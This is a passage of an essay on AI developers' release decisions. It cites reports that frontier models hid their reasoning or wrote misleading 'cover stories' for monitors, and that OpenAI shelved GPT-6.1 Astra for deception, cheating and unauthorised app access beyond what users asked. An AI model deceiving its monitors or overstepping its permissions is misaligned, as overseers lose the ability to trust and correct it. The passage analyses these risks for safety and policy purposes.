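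The period in which people can understand the dangers may also be short. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) quotes a researcher who expects that AI much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. People can understand this kind of deception, but only once they have discovered it.

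### Do developers hold back what they cannot vouch for?

The remaining premise is that someone will build or use AI that no guarantee covers. Developers could prove this premise wrong by holding such AI back, and in autumn 2026 they held back at least one model.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back with them.

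The model's unauthorised behaviour was closely tied to what made it valuable. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The new model was more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a more capable product for safety, at least for a while.

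However, OpenAI held the model back because its researchers could see it misbehaving, so a model that deceived people well enough to pass the tests might have gone on sale. OpenAI did not require a guarantee for work that people can't check. It released GPT-6 Astra without one in September, with extra safeguards, although it had just classed that model's hacking ability as critical. The delay was also short, since Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

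A developer can still use a model that it keeps from the public. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased version of Claude, and Mills reports that unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think future models should stay inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them for uses such as science and mathematics. Others doubt that anyone will find a way to control such models and want the companies to stop training new ones. Because the sources are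 anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many employees hold each view.

Keeping a model internal would limit misuse by customers, but it would do little about an AI with its own goals. The company would probably want to use its strongest model for AI research, where the model could influence its own successors. Anthropic partly accepted this when it told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. But several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

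The companies have started to apply safety rules before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment before wider internal use, and then monitors them closely. These precautions could catch a model that misbehaves in ways people recognise, but they don't establish that its other work is safe.

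OpenAI also proposed a stricter test in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Ideally this would be a full *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI treats that as a distant aim, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A company that insisted on a full safety case today would therefore have to pause its most advanced training, which some of the people who spoke to Mills want.
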